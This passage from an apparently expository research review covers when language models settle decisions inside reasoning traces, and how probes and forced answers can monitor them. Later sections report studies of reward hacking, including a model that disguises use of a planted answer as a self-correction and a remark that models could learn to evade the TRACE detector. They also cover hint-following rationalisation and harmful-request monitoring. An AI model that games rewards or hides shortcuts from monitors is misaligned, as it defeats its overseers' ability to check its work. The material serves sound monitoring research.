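The largest current models may plan further ahead, since planning improved with size in these experiments and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that the training method matters. In ordinary training on human text, a model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" is given the correct word before it predicts the next one, so failing to plan does little harm to its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training may reward planning more.

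### Foresight inside a reasoning trace

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from reasoning traces to predict the next eight tokens, the length of the trace and the final answer. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to reason on these tasks.

One task, called Parity, asks whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. As the models counted through the list, the probe had no idea of the answer until they reached the end:

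| Point in the count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The values are the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer, and guessing gives 0.5. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points in a network were connected. The answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

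Parity is an extreme case because one more digit can always turn odd into even, so a nearly complete count doesn't predict the answer. A model that counts from left to right has no partial answer for a probe to detect, which makes the jump at the end sharper than it would be on most tasks. The models also did little better than chance on Parity when they had to answer without reasoning, so they probably had no answer for a probe to detect at the start.

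On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe's accuracy jumped within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a coarse impression of the answer, not a plan, because it was less accurate than the answers the models gave without reasoning. But the low accuracy may partly reflect the probe, which can miss information that the model would use if it had to answer.

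When the probe was confident, the early signal could still pick out questions on which the rest of the reasoning rarely mattered. The researchers ran the probe over the first five reasoning tokens and made Qwen3-32B answer at once whenever the probe was confident. The model skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity questions. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

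The probes gave little sign that the models had planned the route to the answer. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time when predicting one or two tokens ahead, but accuracy declined for later tokens. Early activations also predicted trace length poorly on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but there the trace length depends on the length of the list, which is given in the prompt.

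Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that early readings of a model's plan can be poor because the plan changes as the model writes. In their theory, a prompt written by a person differs somewhat from what the model would write itself, so the model starts out uncertain and relies on general expectations. As its own text accumulates, the plan shifts and then stabilizes.

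To test this, they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random people in Britain. Activations predicted nearby numbers better than distant ones. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, predictions improved as the list grew, until the activations explained nearly 80% of the variance in the later numbers for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

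A simpler explanation for this improvement is repetition. The models always chose their most probable token, and number lists written that way can easily fall into a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then be predictable without any plan, like the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example.

A second experiment gives the theory mixed support. The models were given 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after numbers drawn by the researchers and 9.4 after numbers it generated itself, as the theory predicts. When the true average was −30, however, Llama's error was larger after its own numbers than after the researchers'. For Qwen, the source of the numbers made no statistically clear difference at any of the seven averages tested. Neither experiment used reasoning traces, so it remains uncertain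 whether plans become firmer during a chain of thought.

### Lookahead that barely affects the move

A reasoning model may also write out possible futures in its trace without using them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a board game in which players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. They had GPT-5 list every move and reply that the models considered in 9,696 traces. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred that depth from their moves rather than from a transcript.

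The researchers then tried to predict each chosen move in two ways. One method used the full tree of moves and replies and assumed that both sides would play well. The other used only the board immediately after each candidate move. This short-sighted method predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. When only one method was right, the short-sighted method was right 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times.

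They also deleted parts of the traces from three models and asked each model to choose again:

| Text removed from the trace | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Concluding paragraphs | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| Conclusion and all analysis of the longest rejected option | 0.0 to 1.2% |
| Conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0 to 60.2% |
| Conclusion and only the deeper lookahead on the chosen move | 2.5 to 4.5% |

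Chen and colleagues conclude that the models generate deep lookahead but don't act on it. The deletions show that the models rarely need the finished lookahead text when they choose a move. The lookahead may still have affected the choice, because the model could have used it earlier to write a short verdict on the move, and that verdict stayed in the trace. Resampling from just before the lookahead would test this. On 40 to 68% of turns, the models chose the same move even after all their analysis of it was deleted, so the board and the rest of the trace were probably enough in those cases.

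### Choices that settle near the end

In *Why2Speak*, probes could detect the choice between speaking and staying silent only near the end of the reasoning. An appendix reports an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the trace, which was not reliably better than a classifier that saw only the conversation. At the end of the trace, the AUROC was 0.976.

The decision may have formed at any point in the last quarter, since the researchers took no readings between its start and its end. They had only 196 examples, and the last probe may partly be detecting what the model had already written. The early result comes from conversations shortened to three lines, and it differed on full conversations, where the probe detected a modest signal before the reasoning began.

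Another experiment suggests that the decision was taking shape before the probe could detect it. The researchers cut the reasoning at the halfway point, where the probe could not yet predict the model's choice, and had the model choose. The model was more likely to make the same choice as after the full trace when given the first half of its real reasoning than when given neutral filler of the same length. The effect was modest but statistically reliable.

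Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found another choice between two options that settles late. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting is always the better choice in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. The model saw the previous ten rounds but didn't know which of five fixed strategies its opponent was following.

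After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers forced the model to say what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The table shows the point at which its belief about the opponent settled, and how reasoning changed its answers:

| Opponent's strategy | Belief settles (median) | Opponent identified, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
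| Always cooperate | 40% | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Choose at random | 67% | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Cooperate until the model defects, then always defect | 82% | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Copy the model's last move | 88% | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Beliefs settled earlier when the opponent was easy to recognise. The action settled at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. Changes in belief tended to come before changes in the action, most clearly with the two opponents that always made the same move. That order fits a model that first works out whom it is facing and then decides what to do, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the action.

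The 98% figure probably makes the choice look later than it was. Tirapongprasert and colleagues count an action as settled only once its probability no longer departs from its final value. If the probability of defecting rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in the last few sentences, the action would count as unsettled until then, even though the model had favoured defecting for a long time. In a similar example from their paper, round 14 against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's belief became stable around the middle of the trace. The probability of defecting rose sharply about five sentences later and stayed high to the end.

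The beliefs themselves could change late, sometimes for the worse. In 94.6% of the rounds that the model finished with the wrong belief about the opponent that copied its moves, it had held the right one earlier in the trace. In one round it held the correct answer for nearly 20 sentences, then abandoned it after reconsidering an old defection. The copying opponent was also the only one against which reasoning made the best action less likely.

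### Reasoning that never finishes

Some traces never reach an answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave 200 AIME problems to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on 43.5% of them. It got 11.5% of those problems right, compared with 96.5% of the problems it finished.

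The researchers ran the problems again and trained probes to predict early whether the model would finish. After 50 tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used visible signs such as repetition and uncertainty about the next token. The probe did no better at any later point up to 300 tokens. Its average advantage over the visible signs was 0.035, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.063).

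Oladri and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state contains the outcome well before anyone can observe it. The evidence for this is weak. AIME problems get harder towards the end of each exam, and 41 of the 87 unfinished traces in the first run came from the last five problems, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. A rule that flagged only those five problems would have had an AUROC of about 0.66, higher than the probe's. The probe may therefore have picked up how hard the question was, which would also explain why its readings didn't improve as the model wrote more. Finished traces averaged about 4,100 tokens, so the study doesn't rule out a stronger signal later.

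### Recognising an answer and working one out

No study has tested this directly, but these results suggest that decisions settle early when the model can recognise the right choice from the prompt, as with anachronisms, recall questions and many tool calls. Decisions seem to settle late when the model has to compute a result through steps that depend on one another, as in Parity and the network problem. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that can do only a limited number of steps in a single pass through its layers.

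The choice in *Why2Speak* has only two options, and everything relevant is in the prompt. A probe could read the choice there in the version of the model trained to answer directly but, given the same kind of conversation, the reasoning version settled on its choice late. Whether a choice is recognisable therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the task.

The games also fit the pattern poorly. The choice between cooperating and defecting could be a computed result, since the best action depends on the opponent, but identifying an opponent that has cooperated in every visible round takes little work. The model still did so only 2% of the time before reasoning.

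By contrast, some computed results are available early. Dalton's models could add six-digit numbers without reasoning, although a half-finished calculation could still cause errors. Oladri and colleagues report that their model reached 95% of its full accuracy on school and competition mathematics with only 256 tokens of reasoning. The limit applied only to the reasoning, and the model could keep calculating in its written answer, which makes this result less surprising. For the competition problems, the uncertainty range for the necessary budget ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

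A better version of the pattern may be that an answer can settle early only if the particular model can reach it in one pass, and even then it may not. Parity would be a good test because researchers can vary the length of the list. They could find the longest list a model handles with reasoning switched off, then switch reasoning on and check whether the answer shifts from settling at the start of the trace to settling at the end once lists exceed that length.

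## How early harmful behaviour can be predicted from a trace

A harmful request usually contains everything a model needs to choose between refusing and complying. If models settle such choices early, a monitor should be able to predict a harmful response long before the model writes it. How well this works depends on the model and the kind of harm. In some cases, settling on an answer unusually early is itself a warning sign.

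### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests from three public test sets. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write a new response from that point, so a trace of 33 sentences yielded 33 responses. The test sets' automatic graders labelled each response safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the model's activation at the end of the sentence before the cut.

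The monitors used for comparison read the text of the reasoning. They included GPT-4.1-nano, a small text classifier fine-tuned for the task, and the graders themselves.

The monitors were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of responses labelled safe that really are safe, and recall is the share of safe responses that the monitor labels safe.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

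F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and it is high only when both are high. Suppose 27 of 100 responses are safe, about the proportion in the main setting. If a monitor labels 30 responses safe and 20 of those actually are, its precision is 67% (20 of 30), its recall is 74% (20 of 27) and its F1 is 70.

The same monitor would have an F1 of 88 on the unsafe responses, because it catches 63 of the 73. Measuring F1 on the safe responses gives lower numbers, but it is the stricter choice here, because a monitor that called everything unsafe would score 0 on the safe responses and 84 on the unsafe ones.

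The probe had a higher F1 than the best text monitor in every setting with traces of 500 tokens:

| Model | Test set | Probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B (main setting) | StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 |
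| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 |

Some of this advantage depends on the cutoff each monitor uses to separate safe from unsafe. The researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cutoff. On that measure, the best text monitor scored about the same as the probe for the R1 Qwen model (53.2 against 52.7) and higher than the probe for the R1 Llama model (61.1 against 54.2).

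People found the task hard too. Seven computer science students judged 60 traces, some after seeing 100 labelled examples and some without seeing any. Their average F1 was 52 with the examples and 57 without. Some students relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", neither of which reliably matched the outcome. In one trace, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gave harmful instructions.

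To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues gave the probe only the first part of a trace and had it predict the response that would follow the whole trace. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose roughly linearly from 50 with no reasoning to 75–80 with the full trace. Guessing at random in proportion to the share of safe responses scores about 27 in the main setting, so the activations contain some information about the response before the reasoning starts. But the researchers say that reliable prediction takes about half of the trace.

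They are more confident in their abstract, where they claim strong performance even on early parts of the trace. This is fair for a probe given half the reasoning, but not for one given only the first few sentences. Probes given at most five sentences scored only 35 to 40 when the response was 50 sentences away, compared with 50 to 60 for probes given 30 to 40 sentences.

These probes had few training examples, since StrongReject has only 313 requests and each combination of distances gave one example per request. Probes trained on the responses that came immediately after each cut predicted distant responses better, even though they weren't trained to predict them. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early. The result could also be explained by the much larger training set these probes had.

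The study covers only whether models refuse harmful requests, and those models had no further safety training after they learned to reason. For the R1 models, F1 levelled off during the trace instead of rising steadily. Every request was harmful, so the results don't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm on ordinary requests.

A prediction about the response can also miss harm in the trace. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a model that refused a request after its reasoning had explored dangerous practical details. In another case, the reasoning treated a request as fictional game content and looked fairly harmless, but the answer contained usable harmful recipes. A developer who shows users the trace would want to catch the first case too.

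### A stronger signal at the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a much stronger early signal in four newer models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They collected about 9,250 harmful and harmless requests and had four classifiers vote on whether each final response was a refusal. A probe trained on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

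A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance. This is a weak control because a trace can open with the same few words whatever the request. A classifier given the whole request would be a stricter control, as with the tool-call probes.

The difference between the two sets of activations was large at the start and end of the trace and smaller in the middle, similar to the dip in the tool-call experiments.

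Ri and colleagues also argue that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning. They cut traces at that point and at later ones, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 even at the earliest cut. The lowest value above 0 is 0.44, when one response differs from the other seven, so all eight must have agreed in more than half of the cases.

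But agreement among responses at one cut doesn't show agreement between cuts. If the model responds directly after the cut, as the description suggests, the measure would be 0 at both cuts even if all eight responses complied at the 20% mark and all eight refused at the end.

Comparing responses with reasoning on and off gives better evidence. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each request in each mode. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. It did not lead any model to refuse both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

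The traces often appeared to switch between refusing and complying. For about 74% of these switches, at least 95 of 100 responses sampled just before the switch already had the same outcome. The other quarter happened while the outcome was still open, so some of the apparent deliberation could have been real.

Ri's team may have found more signal at the start of the trace because they trained on thousands of requests, while Chan's team had a few hundred. Chan's models also lacked later safety training, so the prompt may have done less to determine whether they refused or complied. The gap between the results may also be smaller than it looks, because AUROC and F1 aren't directly comparable.

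### Predicting a response and changing it

An early warning is more useful if someone can still change the outcome. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single early edit can change what a model writes next. They learned a steering direction from the difference between safe and unsafe traces, using 170 pairs in which both traces answered the same prompt. They then added this direction to the activations at one early reasoning token and let the model write the rest freely.

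In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, an edit at the third token raised the share of StrongReject requests that got both a safe trace and a safe answer from 29% to 82%. A classifier triggers the edit, and the refusal rate on harmless requests barely changed. The classifier learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it triggered the edit on every StrongReject request, including those the model would have handled safely. It therefore filters prompts more than it predicts what the model will do on a given run.

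The edit did not always work best at the token where risk was easiest to detect. A probe for risk improved steadily from the prompt to the fifth token, but a direction learned at the fourth token had almost no effect when applied at that token. The direction learned at the third token worked well at both. With the direction and its strength held fixed, edits at the second to sixth tokens had a much larger effect than edits at the seventh to ninth, so waiting for a clearer reading could make a single edit less effective.

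At this position in this model, the early edit to the activations worked almost entirely by changing the next token, and the rest of the trace followed from that token. When the researchers left the activations alone and only swapped in the token the edit would have produced, they got about 98% of the improvement. When they made the edit but kept the original next token, they got almost none.

### Reasoning towards a hinted answer

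A harmful request is visible in the prompt, but a model that follows a misleading hint can write a trace with nothing obviously wrong in it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this by asking multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint favouring each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking that option as correct.

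They sorted the responses to the hinted prompts into three groups:

- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the model keeps its own answer, which differs from the hint.
- Aligned: the model chooses the hinted option with or without the hint.

They then trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the expert and tag hints, they left out traces that mentioned the hint. At the position just before generation, the probes separated motivated cases from the other two groups with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Such performance is useful for choosing which traces to inspect, but far from good enough for blocking answers automatically.

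Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, after dropping the resistant cases, which are easy to identify once the answer is known. On the remaining cases, a probe run before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. A probe run at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for the Qwen and Gemma models and by a smaller margin for Llama. But GPT-5-nano is a small model and was given no labelled examples, while the probes were trained on thousands. A stronger or trained text monitor might close the gap.

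It's also unclear whether the early probe detects a plan to rationalise. A motivated case differs from an aligned one only in what the model would have answered without the hint, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting that the model leans towards an option other than the hinted one. Detecting this lean would still be a useful warning, but the model might not yet have decided to follow the hint.

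Probes identified the hinted option more accurately at some points of the trace than at others. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. At the end of the trace, probes could also identify the hinted option when the model chose a different one, so their accuracy there can't come entirely from detecting the answer the model is about to give.

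### Reward hacking that shows at different times

Developers train many models with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they want. For a coding task, the proxy might be whether the program passes all the tests, while the real goal is a program that works. Reward hacking means using a loophole to score well on the proxy while doing badly on the real goal, for instance by exploiting a bug in the tests.

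In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking at every token. They fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained classifiers to tell from the activations which version had produced a token. They averaged the classifiers' output over layers and used the result as a running probability of hacking. They tested this monitor on other versions of the model, trained on data in which 5 to 90% of the examples showed reward hacking.

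They followed the probability through written reasoning of up to 512 tokens, and its timing depended on the model:

- In Llama 3.1-8B, it was high at the start and then faded.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose towards the end.
- In Falcon3-7B, it rose late when 5 or 10% of the training examples showed hacking, and was more even when the share was higher.

These patterns were much the same for short and long traces. The abstract's emphasis on signals often appearing early fits the results for Llama much better than those for Qwen.

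However, the classifiers learned to recognise a fine-tuned version of the model, not a decision to hack. Fine-tuning may change the activations on every token, including those in honest answers, so the timing could show where these changes are strongest rather than where the model chooses to exploit a loophole.

Wilhelm and colleagues compared their monitor with GPT-4o's labels for answers given without reasoning. F1 was between 76 and 96 for the model versions trained on some hacking examples. But if GPT-4o labelled 82% of one version's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 90. The published scores therefore don't establish that the monitor can separate hacks from honest answers by the same model.

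### Early settling as a warning

Reward hacking can be explicit, where the model describes the loophole in its trace, or implicit, where the trace looks like honest work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose detecting the implicit kind by how early in its trace a model can earn the reward. They assume that using a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task, so a model that uses one should reach that point after very little of its written reasoning, however long the full trace is.

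Their method, TRACE, uses forced answers:

1. Cut the trace at several points and force an answer at each.
2. Compute the average reward for the answers at each point. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model has kept, and take the area under the curve.
4. Flag the trace if its area is larger than the average area for the same model before reward training.

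Here are invented rewards for two traces:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Trace B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.49 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is the average of the four midpoints. For trace A this is (0.90 + 0.925 + 0.975 + 1)/4 = 0.95, and for trace B it is (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.90)/4, or about 0.49. The model earns the full reward by the end of both traces, but it could already earn most of it at the start of trace A, so the written reasoning in A added little. If the average before training was 0.6, TRACE would flag A and not B.

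To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, they put the correct answer in front of the question, where it looked like a problem number. One question was how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, checked whether the route was possible, and then concluded that the answer was 0, the number in front of the question. The text looks like a clumsy self-correction, but when the researchers removed the number, the model no longer corrected itself.

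In another task, the grader also accepted any negative number. Some models learned to solve the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. Their forced answers were negative from early on, so they could keep changing and still earn the reward. TRACE would flag such a trace, but a test of when the answer stops changing could miss it.

The researchers labelled an answer as a hack if it earned the reward only when the loophole was present. For the hidden problem number, they checked this by replacing the number with a wrong one. On a 3-billion-parameter model trained on data that all contained this loophole, TRACE reached an F1 close to 100, compared with about 70 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. On coding tasks with a solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 60, while a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored below 10.

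Text monitors do better when the model has to work something out to use the loophole. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a hint such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model then had to write out the calculation, so the text monitor could detect the model's use of the hint. TRACE is therefore most useful for shortcuts that need no written reasoning.

TRACE also misses some cases. One small model learned to skip its reasoning on a coding task, which left nothing to cut. If the model already used hints before reward training, the threshold would be too high. A model that discovers a loophole late, for example by finding the test file halfway through its work, would not earn a high reward early on. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores during training, models would learn to hack in ways that show only after the full trace.

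### A version that needs no reward

TRACE requires a way to score every forced answer, which a monitor may not have once a model is in use. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, compare the forced answers with the model's own final answer instead. At each cut t,

c(t) = share of forced answers that match the final answer

The trace was cut every 30 tokens, and five answers were sampled at each cut. The self-commitment latency is the fraction of the trace completed when c(t), the share of answers that match, first reaches 0.8, or at least four of the five. If this happens after 60 tokens of a 300-token trace, the latency is 0.2.

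A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without the correct answer given as a hint. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Latency separated the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of 0.878. A simpler measure, the difference between the highest and lowest values of c(t), reached an AUROC of 0.926. This difference is close to 1 when agreement builds up during the trace and 0 when agreement stays the same throughout.

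On the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, the AUROC for latency rose to 0.931, so wrong answers don't explain the result. Shen and colleagues had expected honest traces to show more backtracking, with agreement falling before it rose again, but this measure did no better than chance (0.520).

However, the experiment is an easy test because the hint stayed in the prompt at every cut, so the model could copy it when forced to answer. Nobody had trained the model to exploit loopholes, and prompts rarely give the answer openly. The four hinted traces that ended in a wrong answer had a median latency of 1.0, so a monitor looking for early settling would have missed most of them.

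### Honest answers that settle early

If a model can answer an honest question without reasoning, the curve looks like that of a hack. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model writes several paragraphs before replying "Canberra". It would give the same answer wherever the trace was cut, so the TRACE score would be 1 and the latency close to 0. Shen and colleagues found that answers to some easy problems settled early with or without the hint, and they describe their measure as a reason for suspicion, not proof of hacking.

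Datta and colleagues found that such questions are common in multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that TRACE suits tasks that need reasoning. When they trained models on multiple-choice questions and certain logic puzzles, the models relied less on their written reasoning.

Honest but long-winded reasoning can also raise the score, because the more a model writes after solving a problem, the smaller the share of the trace it needed to solve it. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the model before and after training on questions known to have no loopholes.

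The most direct check is to remove the suspected shortcut and ask again. An honest answer should usually stay the same, while one that relied on the shortcut should often change or become wrong. However, a monitor often won't know what the shortcut is. TRACE may help to find it. Wang and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score alone, and a language model that compared the groups correctly identified the planted problem numbers as the shortcut.

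## Where decisions form in models that reason in hidden vectors

Latent reasoning happens in hidden vectors and leaves no text for a monitor to read, but forced answers and probes still work on it. Researchers have also removed, replaced and edited the vectors, and found that on some tasks the answer hardly depends on them.

### From one hidden vector to the next

Instead of choosing a token and reading it back in, a latent reasoning model reads its own final-layer activation back in at the next position. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write this as

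h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the prompt, F is the model, h_t is the final-layer activation at the latest position, and e_(t+1) is the input at the next position. The function g either leaves h_t unchanged or passes it through a small trained network. The model repeats this for K positions, then resumes writing text. With K = 2, it computes h_0 from the prompt and feeds it back in as e_1, computes h_1 and feeds it back in as e_2, and then writes its answer.

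This takes information from a late layer straight back to an early one, in a vector that can hold much more than one word. The two best-known designs, Coconut and CODI, do no random sampling until the answer begins, so the same prompt always produces the same latent vectors, and resampling from the middle of the latent trace would only reproduce the rest of it. In that sense the prompt determines where the latent reasoning ends, but the model may still need every step to get there.

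Coconut and CODI both learn from worked solutions, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, and each stage of training replaces another written step with latent vectors until no written steps remain. CODI trains a text-reasoning model alongside the latent one and pushes the latent model's activation at one key token towards the text model's.

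Looped models are a variant that runs the same layers several times at one position instead of adding positions. A monitor would have to choose which of these passes to read.

The models in these studies are small, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen3-14B with 14 billion. Researchers trained open models to reason in vectors, usually on one kind of task and with four to six vectors per answer. None of the studies tested a widely used model or established whether any such model reasons this way.

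Latent reasoning uses fewer tokens than reasoning in text but is often less accurate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained several versions of Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic word problems. The version that reasoned in text got 59.4% right, compared with 56.0% for CODI and 35.7% for Coconut, two latent reasoning methods that used less than half as many tokens.

### Stopping after fewer vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested how many latent vectors a model needs. They used both methods to train GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles, with six vectors per answer. The puzzles use invented words. For example, a model is given the statements that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, mixed with many irrelevant ones, and has to conclude that Tom is a zhorpus.

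The researchers ended the latent reasoning after zero to five vectors, forced an answer, and compared it with the answer after all six. They used two measures:

- First match: the smallest number of vectors at which the forced answer equals the full-trace answer.
- Stable match: the smallest number from which the forced answer equals the full-trace answer and no longer changes.

Suppose the forced answers after zero to six vectors are 30, 30, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70. The first match comes after two vectors and the stable match after four.

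The table shows the average stable match as a share of the full trace. For the models that reason in text, the researchers removed whole written steps.

| Base model and task | Text | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA puzzles | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA puzzles | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
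| Llama, ProsQA puzzles | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA puzzles | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six, so the answer was available as soon as they had read the prompt. On arithmetic, the Coconut version of GPT-2 needed about four of its six vectors on average, and the Coconut version of Llama needed between one and two. The number needed varied widely from problem to problem.

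On the puzzles, the researchers found little sign that the model's confidence changed when its answer did not. The probability of the final answer was close to 1 however many vectors the model had used. They also replaced each vector with the average vector for its position, which removes anything specific to the question. This changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

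The puzzle results may mean that the puzzles are so easy that extra steps don't help, or that latent reasoning models owe their good scores to their training instead of the extra steps. The Coconut version of GPT-2 got 98.0% of the ProsQA puzzles right, compared with 76.0% for a version trained to answer immediately and 74.2% for one that reasoned in text. However, the version that answered immediately had never seen the worked solutions, and the Coconut version had gone through the training data twice as many times as the other two.

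To separate the two explanations, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained individual models on the same data to answer in all three ways. The GPT-2 model trained this way with Coconut solved 94.2% of the ProsQA puzzles with latent vectors, 94.2% without any reasoning, and 88.2% with written reasoning. Across both sets of puzzles, both base models and both training methods, using latent vectors instead of no reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the training produced the gain. After this training, the puzzles were easy enough for GPT-2 to answer in one pass, though they weren't easy for every version of the model.

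The same comparison is less informative for arithmetic. The three-way Coconut version of GPT-2 got 22.1% of the problems right with latent vectors and 22.4% without them, but the version trained only for latent reasoning got 33.1%. Learning three modes at once probably weakened the latent one, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the vectors don't help there either.

On the ProsQA puzzles, Coconut's first vector already strongly favoured one candidate, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this candidate was the model's final answer. This also undercuts a well-known interpretation by Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut and suggested that its vectors explore several paths through a puzzle at once and gradually narrow them down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) in which models searched in parallel if they learned latent reasoning from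 scratch, but not if they learned it after ordinary language training. Models that reason in vectors from the start may therefore settle on their answers differently.

### Removing the vectors and copying them between prompts

Aswal and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on ProsQA and arithmetic, and added two versions of Coconut for comparison. One mixed the training stages. The other replaced the recurring vectors with learned tokens that are the same for every question, so nothing passes from a late layer back to an early one.

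Removing all six latent positions had these effects on accuracy:

| Version | GPT-2, puzzles | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, puzzles | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8% | 35.7 → 7.7% | 99.6 → 99.6% | 33.2 → 12.1% |
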